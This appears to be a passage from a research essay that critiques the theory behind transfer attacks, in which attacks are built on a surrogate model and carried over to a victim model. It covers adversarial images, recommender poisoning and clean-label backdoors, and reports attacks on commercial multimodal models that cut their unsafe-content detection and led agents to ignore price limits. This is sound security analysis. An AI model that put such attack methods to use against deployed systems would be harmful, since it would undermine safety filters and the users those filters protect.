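Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained small convolutional networks and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing only the random initialisation between runs, and measured the angles between the resulting weight vectors. Snapshots from a single training run pointed in similar directions. Weight vectors from different runs were "essentially orthogonal", so two of length R would be about 1.41R apart, farther from each other than from zero.

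Shuffling the hidden units of a single network would also produce nearly a right angle, so the angle alone does not show that two networks compute different functions. Fort and colleagues therefore also counted the images that two networks labeled differently. Networks from different runs disagreed much more often than snapshots from one run, which means that the separately trained networks compute different functions and no symmetry can reduce the distance between them to zero.

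Another way to compare two networks is to measure the loss at weighted averages of their parameters, which lie on the straight line between them. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which this loss exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. The barrier is relevant to the proximity argument because the argument's proof follows the same line.

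For deep networks, the barriers are about as high as they can be. Entezari and colleagues found barriers of about 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100 for both VGG-16 and ResNet-18. These match the error rates of random guessing among ten and a hundred labels, so the network halfway between two trained ones has probably lost everything they learned. Shallow networks have lower barriers on easy tasks. With a single wide hidden layer, the barrier was 0.02 on handwritten digits and 0.49 on CIFAR-10. In their experiments, adding layers raised the barrier, while making shallow networks very wide eventually lowered it.

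A loss barrier between two models also implies a minimum distance between them. If the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most β, the loss at the midpoint of a line of length D can exceed the average loss at its ends by at most βD²/8. With β = 10, two models with a midpoint barrier of 1 must be at least 0.89 apart. The absence of a barrier doesn't show that two models are close, since models can be far apart with no barrier between them.

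Studies still usually find high loss barriers between independently trained networks. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes networks trained from different seeds as separate modes with such barriers between them. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that low-loss straight paths typically don't exist between the raw parameters of two networks, but often appear after accounting for symmetries.

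### Models trained from one checkpoint

The surrogate and the victim are more likely to lie close together if they start from the same trained model. Both inherit its order of hidden units and orientation of embeddings, which further training is unlikely to change.

For plain gradient descent, the training settings limit how far apart two fine-tuned models can be. If each of T steps has learning rate η and the developer caps the gradient's length at g, fine-tuning moves a model by at most ηTg, so two models fine-tuned this way from the same starting point lie within 2ηTg of each other. With a learning rate of 0.00001, 1,000 steps and a cap of 1, that distance is at most 0.02. The guarantee is much weaker for Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, because it moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. With the same learning rate and number of steps, the limit on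 how far a model with 7 billion parameters can move from its starting point is about 840. The actual distance will usually be far smaller, because successive steps do not all point the same way.

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found that image classifiers trained from the same pre-trained weights ended up close in parameter space, with no performance barrier between them. Classifiers trained from separate random starting points ended up farther apart, with a barrier between them.

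Language models that started from the same initialisation still show traces of it after a great deal of further training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses only the weights to determine whether two models have independent random initialisations. The test pairs each hidden unit of one model with a similar unit of the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle. Zhu and colleagues proved this under mild conditions on how one of the models was initialised and trained, and it holds even if both models trained on the same data.

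The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the architecture of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens of text, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on, yet its hidden units were still recognisably in their original positions.

Such tests show that models share an ancestor, but not that their parameters are close. *FNF* (2026), which proposes another way to identify related language models, warns that extensive fine-tuning often changes the parameters considerably. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares compact summaries of the weights on a scale where 1 means identical. Ordinary fine-tuned relatives scored at least 0.9727 and unrelated models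 at most 0.2288. These scores sharply separate models with a common ancestor from models without one, but they don't give a value for r, because the weights can change while their summary stays nearly constant. An attacker who has the open model from which the victim descends has a much stronger basis for the second premise than one who trains a surrogate from scratch.

### Matching hidden units

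Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the barriers between independently trained networks with no common ancestor arise mostly from differences in the order of their hidden units. They suggested that if the networks are wide enough, undoing this symmetry by reordering one network's units can remove the barrier along the straight line to the other. They proved this only for untrained networks with a single, very wide hidden layer.

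Their main evidence was indirect, since nobody can search through every ordering of a network's hidden units. They randomly shuffled the hidden units of one trained network several times and measured the barriers between the copies. A suitable reordering would remove all of these barriers, because the copies differ only in the order of their units. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers between copies resembled those between separate training runs, as one would expect if the runs also differed mainly in order.

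Ainsworth and colleagues then found practical ways to match the units. One method searches for the order of units that brings the two parameter vectors closest together. They proved that this problem is intractable for networks with more than two layers, so their algorithm reorders one layer at a time and stops when reordering any single layer no longer brings the vectors closer, which takes seconds to minutes. On handwritten digits it removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10 it did so for very wide versions of ResNet-20, but not at the standard width. On ImageNet it reduced the barrier by 67%.

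Later work has confirmed that the success of matching depends heavily on width. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still found large barriers between ResNet-20 networks after matching, both at the standard width and at twice that width. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) reduced the barrier between two matched ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from 76% to 20% by correcting the scale of the activations in the averaged networks. But this correction changes only the averaged networks, so it doesn't bring the two matched networks any closer together.

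Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a task with two good solutions that no reordering can connect without a barrier. Ordinary training doesn't reach these solutions, so the success of matching must depend partly on which solutions the training algorithm tends to find. For linear networks with invertible weight matrices, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that reordering is enough to connect any two minima by a path of minima, though the path need not be straight or short.

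Transformers have more symmetries, and reordering alone leaves a considerable barrier. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) uses two further kinds of symmetry. The first involves the residual stream, a shared vector that every layer reads from and adds its result to. After slightly rewriting the normalisation layers, one can rotate this vector and adjust the surrounding weights without changing any output. The second is within an attention head, where only certain products of weight matrices matter, so one can multiply one matrix in a product by any invertible matrix and the next by its inverse.

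Theus and colleagues tested these symmetries on small six-layer transformers trained from separate random initialisations. The table gives the loss barriers for vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and for two GPT-2-style language models on a collection of books.

| Method of alignment | Vision transformers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Matching by activations | 1.27 | 4.04 |
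| Matching by weights, with rotation | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only in the residual stream | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The learned methods adjust the alignment to directly lower the loss of the averaged models. They show that the models can be aligned so that a low-loss path connects them, but they do not minimize the distance between the models' parameters.

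Matching usually aligns two networks at a time. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the existing evidence supports a separate reordering for each pair, not a single reordering of each network that connects it to all the others at once. Averaging many models requires the stronger property, but the proximity argument needs only the pairwise one, because it compares the surrogate with one victim at a time and each victim can have its own alignment.

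### Replacing raw distance with aligned distance

The best repair of the second premise is to measure distance only after alignment. If g stands for any symmetry of the victim's architecture, the aligned distance is

d(θ_s, θ_v) = the minimum over all g of ‖θ_s − g(θ_v)‖.

The proof of the bound still works with this distance. A symmetry leaves every output of the victim the same, so A(g(θ_v)) = A(θ_v). We can therefore apply the bound to the aligned copy g(θ_v) instead of θ_v, and the radius r only has to cover the aligned distance. The attacker does not need to know the right symmetry, which appears only in the proof and may change each time the platform retrains on new fake data. However, the symmetry must be exact. Theus and colleagues also obtain good averaged models by blending several units into one, but such a blend can change the victim's outputs and possibly the attack loss.

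The mirror-image recommender has an aligned distance of zero from the original. The same is true of any two matrix factorisation models that give identical scores, use all available embedding dimensions, and have both reached a point where the gradient of the same penalised training loss is zero. At such a point, the user embeddings are as spread out as the item embeddings in every direction, because otherwise slightly stretching one set and shrinking the other to match would lower the penalty without changing the scores. Only rotations and reflections preserve both the scores and this balance, so alignment removes all the distance between the two models, however far apart they were before.

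Two training runs that differ in their data or their loss will not produce identical scores, and the radius allows only small differences. Suppose that, after perfect alignment, two models agree exactly on 9,245 of the 9,246 unit-length embeddings. If the last one differs by 3 degrees, that difference alone exceeds the radius of 0.05. The aligned distance between two sets of embeddings is easy to compute because the best rotation has a closed-form solution, which Theus and colleagues also use for the residual stream.

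In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) measured the distance between neural networks trained with different seeds, before and after matching. Matching reorders the units of one network to bring it as close as possible to the other. They then computed the barrier at the midpoint between the two. In the table, MLP means a plain network of fully connected layers, and Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

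| Network and data | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Barrier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% | 0.17 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% | −0.18 |
| MLP, handwritten digits | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% | −0.03 |

Matching nearly removes the barriers, and for the two MLPs the averaged network has a lower loss than either of the networks it averages. But matching hardly brings the networks any closer together. Suppose the two ResNet-20 weight vectors were equally long and at right angles before matching, as the measurements of Fort and colleagues suggest. Each then had a length of about 503, and reducing the distance between them by 7%, to 661, still leaves an angle of about 82 degrees. The aligned victim would be farther from the surrogate than the all-zero network is, at about 503,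 so the objection to a large radius applies again.

Ito and colleagues conclude that matching does not remove barriers by bringing networks close together. They explain its success by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, each of which responds to one direction of the input with a certain strength, called a singular value. Separately trained networks have nearly the same singular values, but their directions differ. Matching mainly aligns the directions of the strongest parts, which largely determine the output. The many weaker parts remain unaligned and account for much of the distance between the networks, but they have little effect on the output.

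They also estimated the barrier with a second-order approximation, using the gradients and curvatures at the two networks. This approximation should be accurate if the networks are close. For ResNet-20 the estimate was 7.5 and the true barrier was 0.17, so local information is a poor guide to the barrier at these distances.

The direction of a parameter change can matter more than its length. Kiss and colleagues moved trained ResNet-20 networks in random directions, by up to the distance between two separately trained networks. For the widest networks, they report that accuracy changed only slightly throughout, although moving the same distance towards an unmatched network usually passes through very poor models. When they extended the move to five times that distance, accuracy held at first and then fell sharply. An argument based only on a radius covers every direction, so it must hold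 for the worst one.

The distances that Ito and colleagues measured are upper limits on the aligned distance. Their search covers only reorderings and may miss the best one, and other symmetries might bring the networks closer. But at r = 661, the curvature term βr²/2 stays below 1 only if β is less than about 0.000005. A defender of the proximity argument would have to show either that the aligned distance is far smaller than the measured distances or that β is that small.

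## When the victim has a different architecture

The aligned distance only makes sense if the surrogate and the victim have the same architecture. The proximity argument also assumes that both models' parameters lie in the same space and that the attack loss is the same function of the parameters for both. These assumptions are in doubt when an attack crosses architectures, as many successful attacks do.

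### Parameters that cannot be subtracted

To compute θ_v − θ_s, we need to match each entry of one vector with an entry of the other. This is easy when one model is a special case of the other. For example, the linear classifier with the score 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ also has the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂, with weights (0.8, 0.6, 0), so we can measure its distance from any other classifier of that form.

Most pairs of architectures have no such correspondence. A logistic regression has a weight for each pixel, while a decision tree has a list of pixels and thresholds, yet Papernot and colleagues found that attacks transfer well from the first to the second. We could pad the shorter vector with zeros, but the distance would then depend on the order in which we list the parameters. The proof of the bound would still fail, because it follows the attack loss along the straight line between the two models,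 and there is no model halfway between a decision tree and a logistic regression.

### One table of embeddings, two sets of scores

Recommender systems look like a better case. *LightGCN* (2020), which introduced the model of that name, points out that the model's only trainable parameters are the initial embeddings, so it is the same size as matrix factorisation. If the embeddings have the same length in both models, the two parameter vectors correspond entry by entry, and each embedding belongs to the same user or item in both.

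Matrix factorisation takes the dot product of these embeddings directly, while LightGCN first links each user to the items in that user's history. For each user and item, it then computes a weighted sum of the embeddings linked to it, and may repeat this step several times. It averages the results with the original embeddings before taking the dot product. *How Powerful is Graph Convolution for Recommendation?* (2021) writes the steps before the dot product as multiplying the table of embeddings θ by a matrix, here called P, which depends only on the links.

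*How Does Message Passing Improve Collaborative Filtering?* (Ju, Shiao and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with a single round of averaging, LightGCN's score contains the dot product from matrix factorisation and three other kinds of term. These compare the user with other users of the item, the item with other items in the user's history, and those other items with those other users.

The extra terms can reverse the result of an attack. Suppose a real user has watched one film, a fake user has watched the film the attacker wants to promote, and there are no other links.

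| | Embedding in the table | After LightGCN's averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Real user | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Film the real user watched | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Promoted film | (0.5, −1) | (0.25, −1) |
| Fake user | (0, −1) | (0.25, −1) |

Matrix factorisation correctly gives each user's own film a score of 1, and predicts a score of 0.5 for the real user and the promoted film. LightGCN predicts −0.25 from the same table. If the attack loss for a score of s is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), it is 0.47 for matrix factorisation and 0.83 for LightGCN. A positive score gives a loss below 0.693. If the platform recommends films with positive scores, the attack succeeds on matrix factorisation and fails on LightGCN, even though the distance between their parameters is zero.

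To measure how much the averaging matters, Ju and colleagues trained LightGCN as usual and then computed its scores without the averaging. A standard measure of the quality of the top twenty recommendations fell by 25.9% on Yelp, 29.7% on Gowalla and 14.5% on Amazon books. But a matrix-factorisation model trained from the start with the same loss came within 5% of LightGCN on all three datasets. The two architectures can therefore make about equally good recommendations, but a table that suits one may suit the other badly. These figures measure recommendation quality, but the attack loss depends on the same scores.

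### The bound with the missing term

Let A_s be the attack loss as a function of the parameters under the surrogate's scoring rule, and A_v the attack loss under the victim's. The original proof bounds A_s(θ_v), the loss the surrogate would have if it were given the victim's parameters. To reach the victim's actual loss, we have to add the gap between the two functions:

A_v(θ_v) ≤ A_s(θ_s) + r‖∇A_s(θ_s)‖ + βr²/2 + [A_v(θ_v) − A_s(θ_v)].

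In the example, r is zero and the gap is 0.35. A smaller radius or a flatter surrogate loss does not limit the gap. An attacker who knew that the victim was LightGCN could estimate the gap by applying the averaging to the surrogate's table, but could instead use LightGCN as the surrogate.

Matrix factorisation with the table Pθ gives the same scores as LightGCN with the table θ, so A_v(θ) = A_s(Pθ). For this pair of models, the original bound therefore holds without the extra term if Pθ_v, the victim's table after averaging, lies within r of θ_s. But Xie and colleagues assume that the trained embeddings themselves are close, and averaging can move a table a long way. In the example, it moves the table by 0.79, about sixteen times their attack radius of 0.05, and no rotation reduces that distance.

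In a poisoning attack, the fake users also enter LightGCN's graph and change P. If we delete the fake user's link in the example and keep every embedding fixed, LightGCN's score for the promoted film rises from −0.25 to 0. A matrix-factorisation surrogate has no graph, so its gradients omit this effect of the fake data.

The gap can also be negative, meaning the attack works better on the victim than one would predict from the surrogate's loss. The existing attack that Xie and colleagues tested raised the promoted items' top-ten appearances by 22% on LightGCN but by only 16% on BPR. BPR is a matrix-factorisation model that scores items exactly as the surrogate does but trains on a different loss, so a shared scoring rule evidently does not guarantee better transfer.

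### Trading a parameter change for an input change

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who wants an altered image with a high average classification loss over image classifiers of every architecture. Nobody can compute this average, so the paper assumes that each victim has the surrogate's architecture but parameters θ_s + η, for some change η.

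They then claim that a small change in the input can match the effect of a small change in the parameters. According to their proposition, for every input x and every small η there is an input change δ such that f(x; θ + η) and f(x + δ; θ) differ by at most a small number γ. They conclude that the attacker can ignore the unknown parameters and look for an altered image whose loss stays high when the image shifts slightly.

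In the proof, changing the parameters by η changes the output by at most some small e, because the output is continuous in the parameters. If the output changes by at most L per unit of input, then an input change of size at most e/L also changes the output by at most e. By the triangle inequality, the output after the parameter change and the output after the input change are within 2e of each other.

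Setting δ = 0 already satisfies the proposition, with a difference of at most e instead of 2e. The proof shows that neither small change affects the output much, but not that the input change reproduces the effect of the parameter change. The substitution would be useful only if the difference were much smaller than the effect of η itself.

Calculus tells us when this is possible. Let J_x and J_θ be the matrices that list how fast each output changes with each input entry and each parameter. For small changes, the input change has to satisfy

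J_x δ = J_θ η.

If changes to the input can move all the outputs independently, an exactly matching δ exists for every sufficiently small η. An ImageNet classifier often has enough input dimensions for this, since a typical image has 150,528 pixel values and the model has 1,000 outputs.

When a model has more outputs than its input can control independently, a parameter change may have no equivalent input change. For example, a classifier might have a single positive input x and choose the label with the higher of two scores, θ₁x and θ₂x. With θ = (1, 1.05) and x = 1, the scores are 1 and 1.05, so it chooses label 2. Raising θ₁ by 0.1 changes the scores to 1.10 and 1.05, so it chooses label 1. The original classifier chooses label 2 for every positive input, so no input change can reproduce the new decision. The input change δ that brings the original classifier's scores closest to the new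 ones still leaves them 0.072 apart, compared with 0.1 for no input change.

When the input gradient vanishes, there may also be no input change that matches a parameter change. Suppose a model outputs θ − x² and the input is x = 0. Raising θ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, but no input brings the original model's output above θ. Lowering θ by 0.01 can be matched, but only with an input change of 0.1, ten times as large as the parameter change. For a parameter change of 0.0001, the ratio is a hundred. In their attack, Chen and colleagues deliberately look for altered images where the loss has a small input gradient, which is where matching a parameter change takes the largest input changes.

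Even if repaired, the proposition would cover only small parameter changes within one architecture, so it would not apply to a ResNet-50 surrogate and a VGG-16 victim. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a common architecture may fail in practice. Their attack does transfer from ResNet-50 to convolutional networks and transformers of other designs, but the proposition can't explain that transfer.

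Chen and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity to parameter changes predicts transfer. They added random noise to the parameters of ResNet-50 and measured how much its outputs on 100 altered images changed. The images with the most stable outputs tended to have the largest effect on VGG-16, with a correlation of −0.64 between the change in output and the effect. The measure was less good at ranking attacks. At the lowest noise level, it rated a plain momentum attack above PGN, a newer method that transferred far better to every victim. They suspect that they drew too few noise samples. A stable output may therefore be a useful sign that an attack will transfer, but they measured stability only near ResNet-50's parameters, and VGG-16 is not in that neighbourhood.

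### Assuming that outputs are close

A simpler argument ignores parameters and assumes that the two models give similar outputs. If the surrogate gives the attacker's label a probability of 82% on an altered image, and the victim's probabilities differ from the surrogate's by at most 5 percentage points on that image, then the victim gives the label a probability of at least 77% and the attack transfers. This works for any two architectures. It also avoids the problem of symmetries, which change the parameters but not the outputs.

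*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an assumption of this type. A clean-label backdoor is a poisoning attack that hides a faint pattern, the trigger, in some training images of one class without changing their labels. The trained model behaves normally except on images containing the trigger, which it assigns to that class. In this paper, the attack adds the trigger while an image generator is producing additional training data.

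They assume that some parameter setting θ* of the victim reproduces the surrogate's outputs to within η on every input (here η is a difference between outputs, not a change in parameters). Let ξ be the surrogate's average loss on the poisoned training data and α the share of the target class that the attacker poisons. Their theorem then bounds the victim's expected loss on clean images by

(4 − 2α)/(1 − α) · (ξ + 2η)

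plus terms that shrink as the dataset grows. With α = 20%, as in their experiments, the factor in front is 4.5.

This guarantees only that the backdoor does little harm to the victim's ordinary performance, which helps it stay hidden. To guarantee that the trigger works, Xiang and colleagues rely on a theorem from earlier work, whose separate conditions do not require the surrogate and the victim to be close. One condition is that a cleanly trained model should give the target class a low probability when the trigger is added to images of that class, since the victim then has to learn the trigger to fit those images' labels.

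The assumption also requires only that some parameters θ* would bring the victim close to the surrogate, whether or not training finds them. If the two share an architecture, we can set θ* to the surrogate's parameters, which makes η zero. The assumption therefore holds for every such victim, including one on which the attack fails. It still suffices for the theorem about clean images if training finds the lowest possible loss, because the trained victim then fits the poisoned data at least as well as θ* does. But two models can fit the same training data and disagree on other inputs, so closeness at θ* implies nothing about how the trained victim responds to the trigger.

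For other architectures, Xiang and colleagues appeal to the universal approximation theorem, by which sufficiently large networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The theorem gives no value of η for a victim of fixed size. Their experiments used ResNet-18 as the surrogate and measured how often the trigger produced the attacker's label.

| Victim | CIFAR-10 subset | ImageNet subset | CelebA subset |
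|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (same as surrogate) | 98.3% | 72.4% | 97.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 74.1% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| VGG-13 | 76.4% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| ViT-Small | 84.9% | 50.0% | 98.2% |

On two of the three datasets, the most vulnerable architecture was not the surrogate's own. VGG-13 was more vulnerable on the ImageNet subset, and ViT-Small was slightly more vulnerable on the CelebA subset. Attacks on ViT-Small, which is a transformer and so the least similar to ResNet-18 in design, had both the lowest success rate in the table and one of the highest.

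### Commercial multimodal models

Surrogate and victim differ most in attacks on commercial multimodal models, which give text answers to questions about images. The surrogates are usually public versions of CLIP, a much smaller model with an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The attacker slightly changes a source image until CLIP's vector for it resembles that of an unrelated target image, then gives the altered image to the commercial model.

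Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, optimised a transfer attack on three CLIP models without querying any victim. They altered 1,000 photographs by at most 16 of 255 levels per pixel. Each victim then described both the altered image and the target image, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a success.

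The average success rate on ten commercial models was 77.1%. It was 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1, and the lowest rate was 62.3%, on MiMo V2.5. On six of the ten models, the average fell from 81.4% to 47.7% when the permitted change was halved from 16 to 8 levels. A single CLIP surrogate still achieved an average of 60% on the same six models at 16 levels.

The altered images also affected other tasks. When Nie and colleagues asked models to check images for unsafe content, the attack reduced the share of unsafe images detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

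*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tests how much querying the victim helps by comparing two versions of one attack on 100 pairs of images. Both versions cover parts of the source image to find which regions most affect a model's description of it, then concentrate the attack on those regions. One version gets the descriptions from Qwen3-VL, an open model, and never queries the victim while building the attack. The other sends the victim 121 queries per image. In both, the attacker computes all gradients on the same eight public image encoders.

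| Victim | No queries to the victim | 121 queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 70% |

The queries added four to six successes in 100, and chance could explain much of that difference, so most of the success comes from transfer. However, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted a similarity of 0.3 as a success, so their rates are not comparable with those of Nie and colleagues. Results for the same attack can also vary widely between papers. The earlier M-Attack succeeded on Claude 4.6 42.8% of the time in Nie and colleagues' tests, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 9% of the time in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's, despite their looser threshold.

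Parameter proximity cannot explain these successes. The three CLIP models of Nie and colleagues differ in size, so no victim's parameter vector could be close to all three. A commercial model also generates its answers with a large language model, which has no counterpart in CLIP. The attack losses differ too, since the surrogate's compares vectors while the attacker's aim concerns the text the victim generates. Even if we could define a distance between the models' parameters, it would not bound the gap between these losses.

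Some multimodal models contain a version of CLIP, so the parameter-proximity argument might still apply to their image encoders. One of these models, LLaVA v1.6, was the most vulnerable of the 24 commercial and open models that Nie and colleagues tested, at 95.5%. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of altered images that lead AI agents to ignore price limits, reports a preliminary test on different encoders. The attack succeeded in 82% of cases on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT, so a related encoder may make transfer easier. But the EVA-CLIP and InternViT encoders in this test have billions of parameters, many times more than the CLIP encoder, so their parameter distance from it is undefined. If the relationship between encoders matters, it must work through something else they share, such as the way they represent images.

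## How smooth the loss must be, and how loose the bound is

The fourth premise of the proximity argument is that the attack loss is β-smooth in the parameters. Xie and colleagues assume this without estimating β. If β is large, the curvature term βr²/2 makes the bound useless even at small r, and for many models no finite β holds over the whole parameter space.

### Smoothness everywhere, in a ball and at a point

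The second derivatives of a loss with respect to the parameters form a matrix, the Hessian H. For a direction d of length 1, dᵀHd is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The largest eigenvalue of H is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upwards most sharply.

A loss is globally smooth if one β limits its curvature at every point in the parameter space, and locally smooth if β does so within a ball around the surrogate. The Hessian at the surrogate describes only that one point. To see which of these the bound needs, we can write the victim's loss exactly. With ζ = θ_v − θ_s,

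A(θ_v) = A(θ_s) + ∇A(θ_s)·ζ + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) ζᵀH(θ_s + tζ)ζ dt.

The integral depends only on the curvature along the line from the surrogate to the victim. The attacker does not know where that line runs, so β has to bound the curvature throughout the ball, not just at the surrogate. The loss does not have to be β-smooth outside the ball.

For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by 50 weights in turn, like a 50-layer network with one unit per layer. Let the attack loss be the model's output for the input 1. When all the weights are 1, the loss is 1 and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is 49. Raising every weight by 0.1 moves the parameters by a distance of 0.71. The new loss estimated from the gradient and curvature at the starting point is 18, but the actual loss is 117, and the largest eigenvalue has risen to about 4,750.

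The curvature at a point can also be misleadingly high. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) discusses smooth bowls covered in fine ripples. If we add the ripple 0.0001·sin(1000x) to the loss x²/2, the largest curvature rises from 1 to 101, even though the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.0001 at any point.

The attack can do worse than its gradient predicts only if the attack loss curves upward. In an untargeted evasion attack, the attack loss is the negative of the classification loss on the altered image, so this happens in directions where the classification loss curves downward.

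### Why no single β covers the parameter space

A network with ReLU units has no global smoothness constant β, because its gradient can jump where a unit switches on. Suppose the attack loss is max(0, w) and the surrogate is at w = −0.01. The loss, slope and curvature there are all zero, so a bound that uses the local curvature predicts zero loss at any distance. But a victim at w = 0.99 has a loss of 0.99. The Lipschitz version of the bound still holds, because the slope never exceeds 1. The two models are a distance of 1 apart, so it limits the victim's loss to 1.

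The jumps don't matter if the ball is so small that no unit switches within it. They also matter less when the attack loss averages over many inputs, because the units switch at different parameter values for different inputs. The loss for an evasion attack on a single image is not averaged this way.

Matrix factorisation also has no global β, even without ReLU units, because it multiplies parameters together. For one user with embedding u, a promoted film with embedding a, and one other film with embedding zero, the attack loss that Xie and colleagues use to promote films to all users is ln(1 + e^(−ua)). At u = 0, its curvature in the direction of u is a²/4, which grows without limit as a increases. The fourth premise is therefore false for their own surrogate if it has to hold everywhere.

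Within their attack radius of 0.05, though, it is reasonable. Their attack loss on MovieLens-1M sums one term for each pairing of 6,014 users with five promoted films. If no embedding is longer than 1, each term lies between about 6 and 10. Differentiating this loss gives a β of at most about 300 and a gradient length of at most about 16,000. At a radius of 0.05, the gradient term of the bound is then at most 800 and the curvature term about 0.4. Averaged over the 30,070 user-film pairs, the bound allows a rise of less than 0.03 per pair.

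The bound is useless when the models are 136 apart, the distance a random rotation typically produces. A ball of this radius contains the all-zero model, where the largest eigenvalue is about √(6,014 × 5), or 173, so the curvature term is at least 1.6 million. By comparison, the attack loss is only 243,000 even on the all-zero model, where no attack works. Smoothness is a problem for this recommender only because the models are so far apart.

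In deeper models, the constants can be very large even on a bounded set of parameters. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer's output is Lipschitz in its parameters on such a set, with a constant that does not depend on input length but is a product of the constants for the individual steps. The bound in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) contains L_in raised to the power of the number of blocks, where L_in limits how much one block can magnify a change in its input. If L_in is 2, this factor is about 4.3 billion for 32 blocks.

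These products are calculated as if every layer magnified the change as much as it can, which may never happen on real data. Similar bounds for changes in the input are just as extreme. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025) needed an upper bound of 10²⁶⁴ to match the accuracy of an ordinary small language model.

### Curvature measurements in language models

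In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of curvature called critical sharpness. It requires less computation than the largest eigenvalue, which they consider impractical to compute for large language models. They find the smallest learning rate η_c at which a step in the direction of the next training update would raise the loss. The critical sharpness is 2/η_c, and finding it takes only five or six evaluations of the loss.

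If the loss is quadratic along the step, critical sharpness under plain gradient descent is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how strongly the gradient points along each eigenvector. This average can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, so it gives a lower bound on β, but the attacker needs an upper bound. Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness in OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that curvature tends to increase during training.

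In smaller models trained by plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate η, the largest eigenvalue typically rises to about 2/η and then fluctuates around that value. At a learning rate of 0.1, that value is 20. The matched ResNet-20 networks would need a β below about 0.000005, which by the same rule corresponds to a learning rate above 400,000.

Kalra and colleagues also measure the curvature of one loss while a model trains on another, for example the pre-training loss during fine-tuning. Applying the proximity argument requires a similar measurement, the curvature of the attack loss around a surrogate trained on its own training loss.

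Other work estimates the Hessian's eigenvalues directly. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) does so for a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, and Granziol and Juarev do so for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion. On a sample of Wikipedia text, the OpenAI model's Hessian had extremely large negative eigenvalues, so the loss curves sharply downwards in some parameter directions. If the loss on an attacked input did the same, a small parameter change in one of those directions could make an untargeted attack fail. Granziol and Juarev call their eigenvalue result only indicative because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model.

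The method estimates curvature by comparing gradients at two points a small step apart. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the largest eigenvalues stood out for steps of 0.0001 and 0.001 but not for 0.00001 or 0.01. The estimate is unreliable when the step is small enough for rounding errors to matter or large enough for the curvature to change. Such measurements therefore describe the curvature only over distances far smaller than those between separately trained models.

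### The worst direction and a typical direction

Older measurements on ResNet-50 show how much the direction matters. In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) tried to build better surrogates for attacks on image classifiers by continuing to train a ResNet-50 at a high learning rate, collecting models along the way and averaging their parameters. They measured the Hessian of the ordinary classification loss on 10,000 training images, then moved each model's parameters in random directions up to a distance of 100 and recorded how much the loss rose.

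| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Worst-direction term at distance 100 | Predicted rise in a random direction | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 558 | 16,258 | 2,790,000 | 3.2 | 6.67 |
| One model from the extra training | 168 | 4,295 | 840,000 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| Average of those models | 30 | 1,837 | 150,000 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

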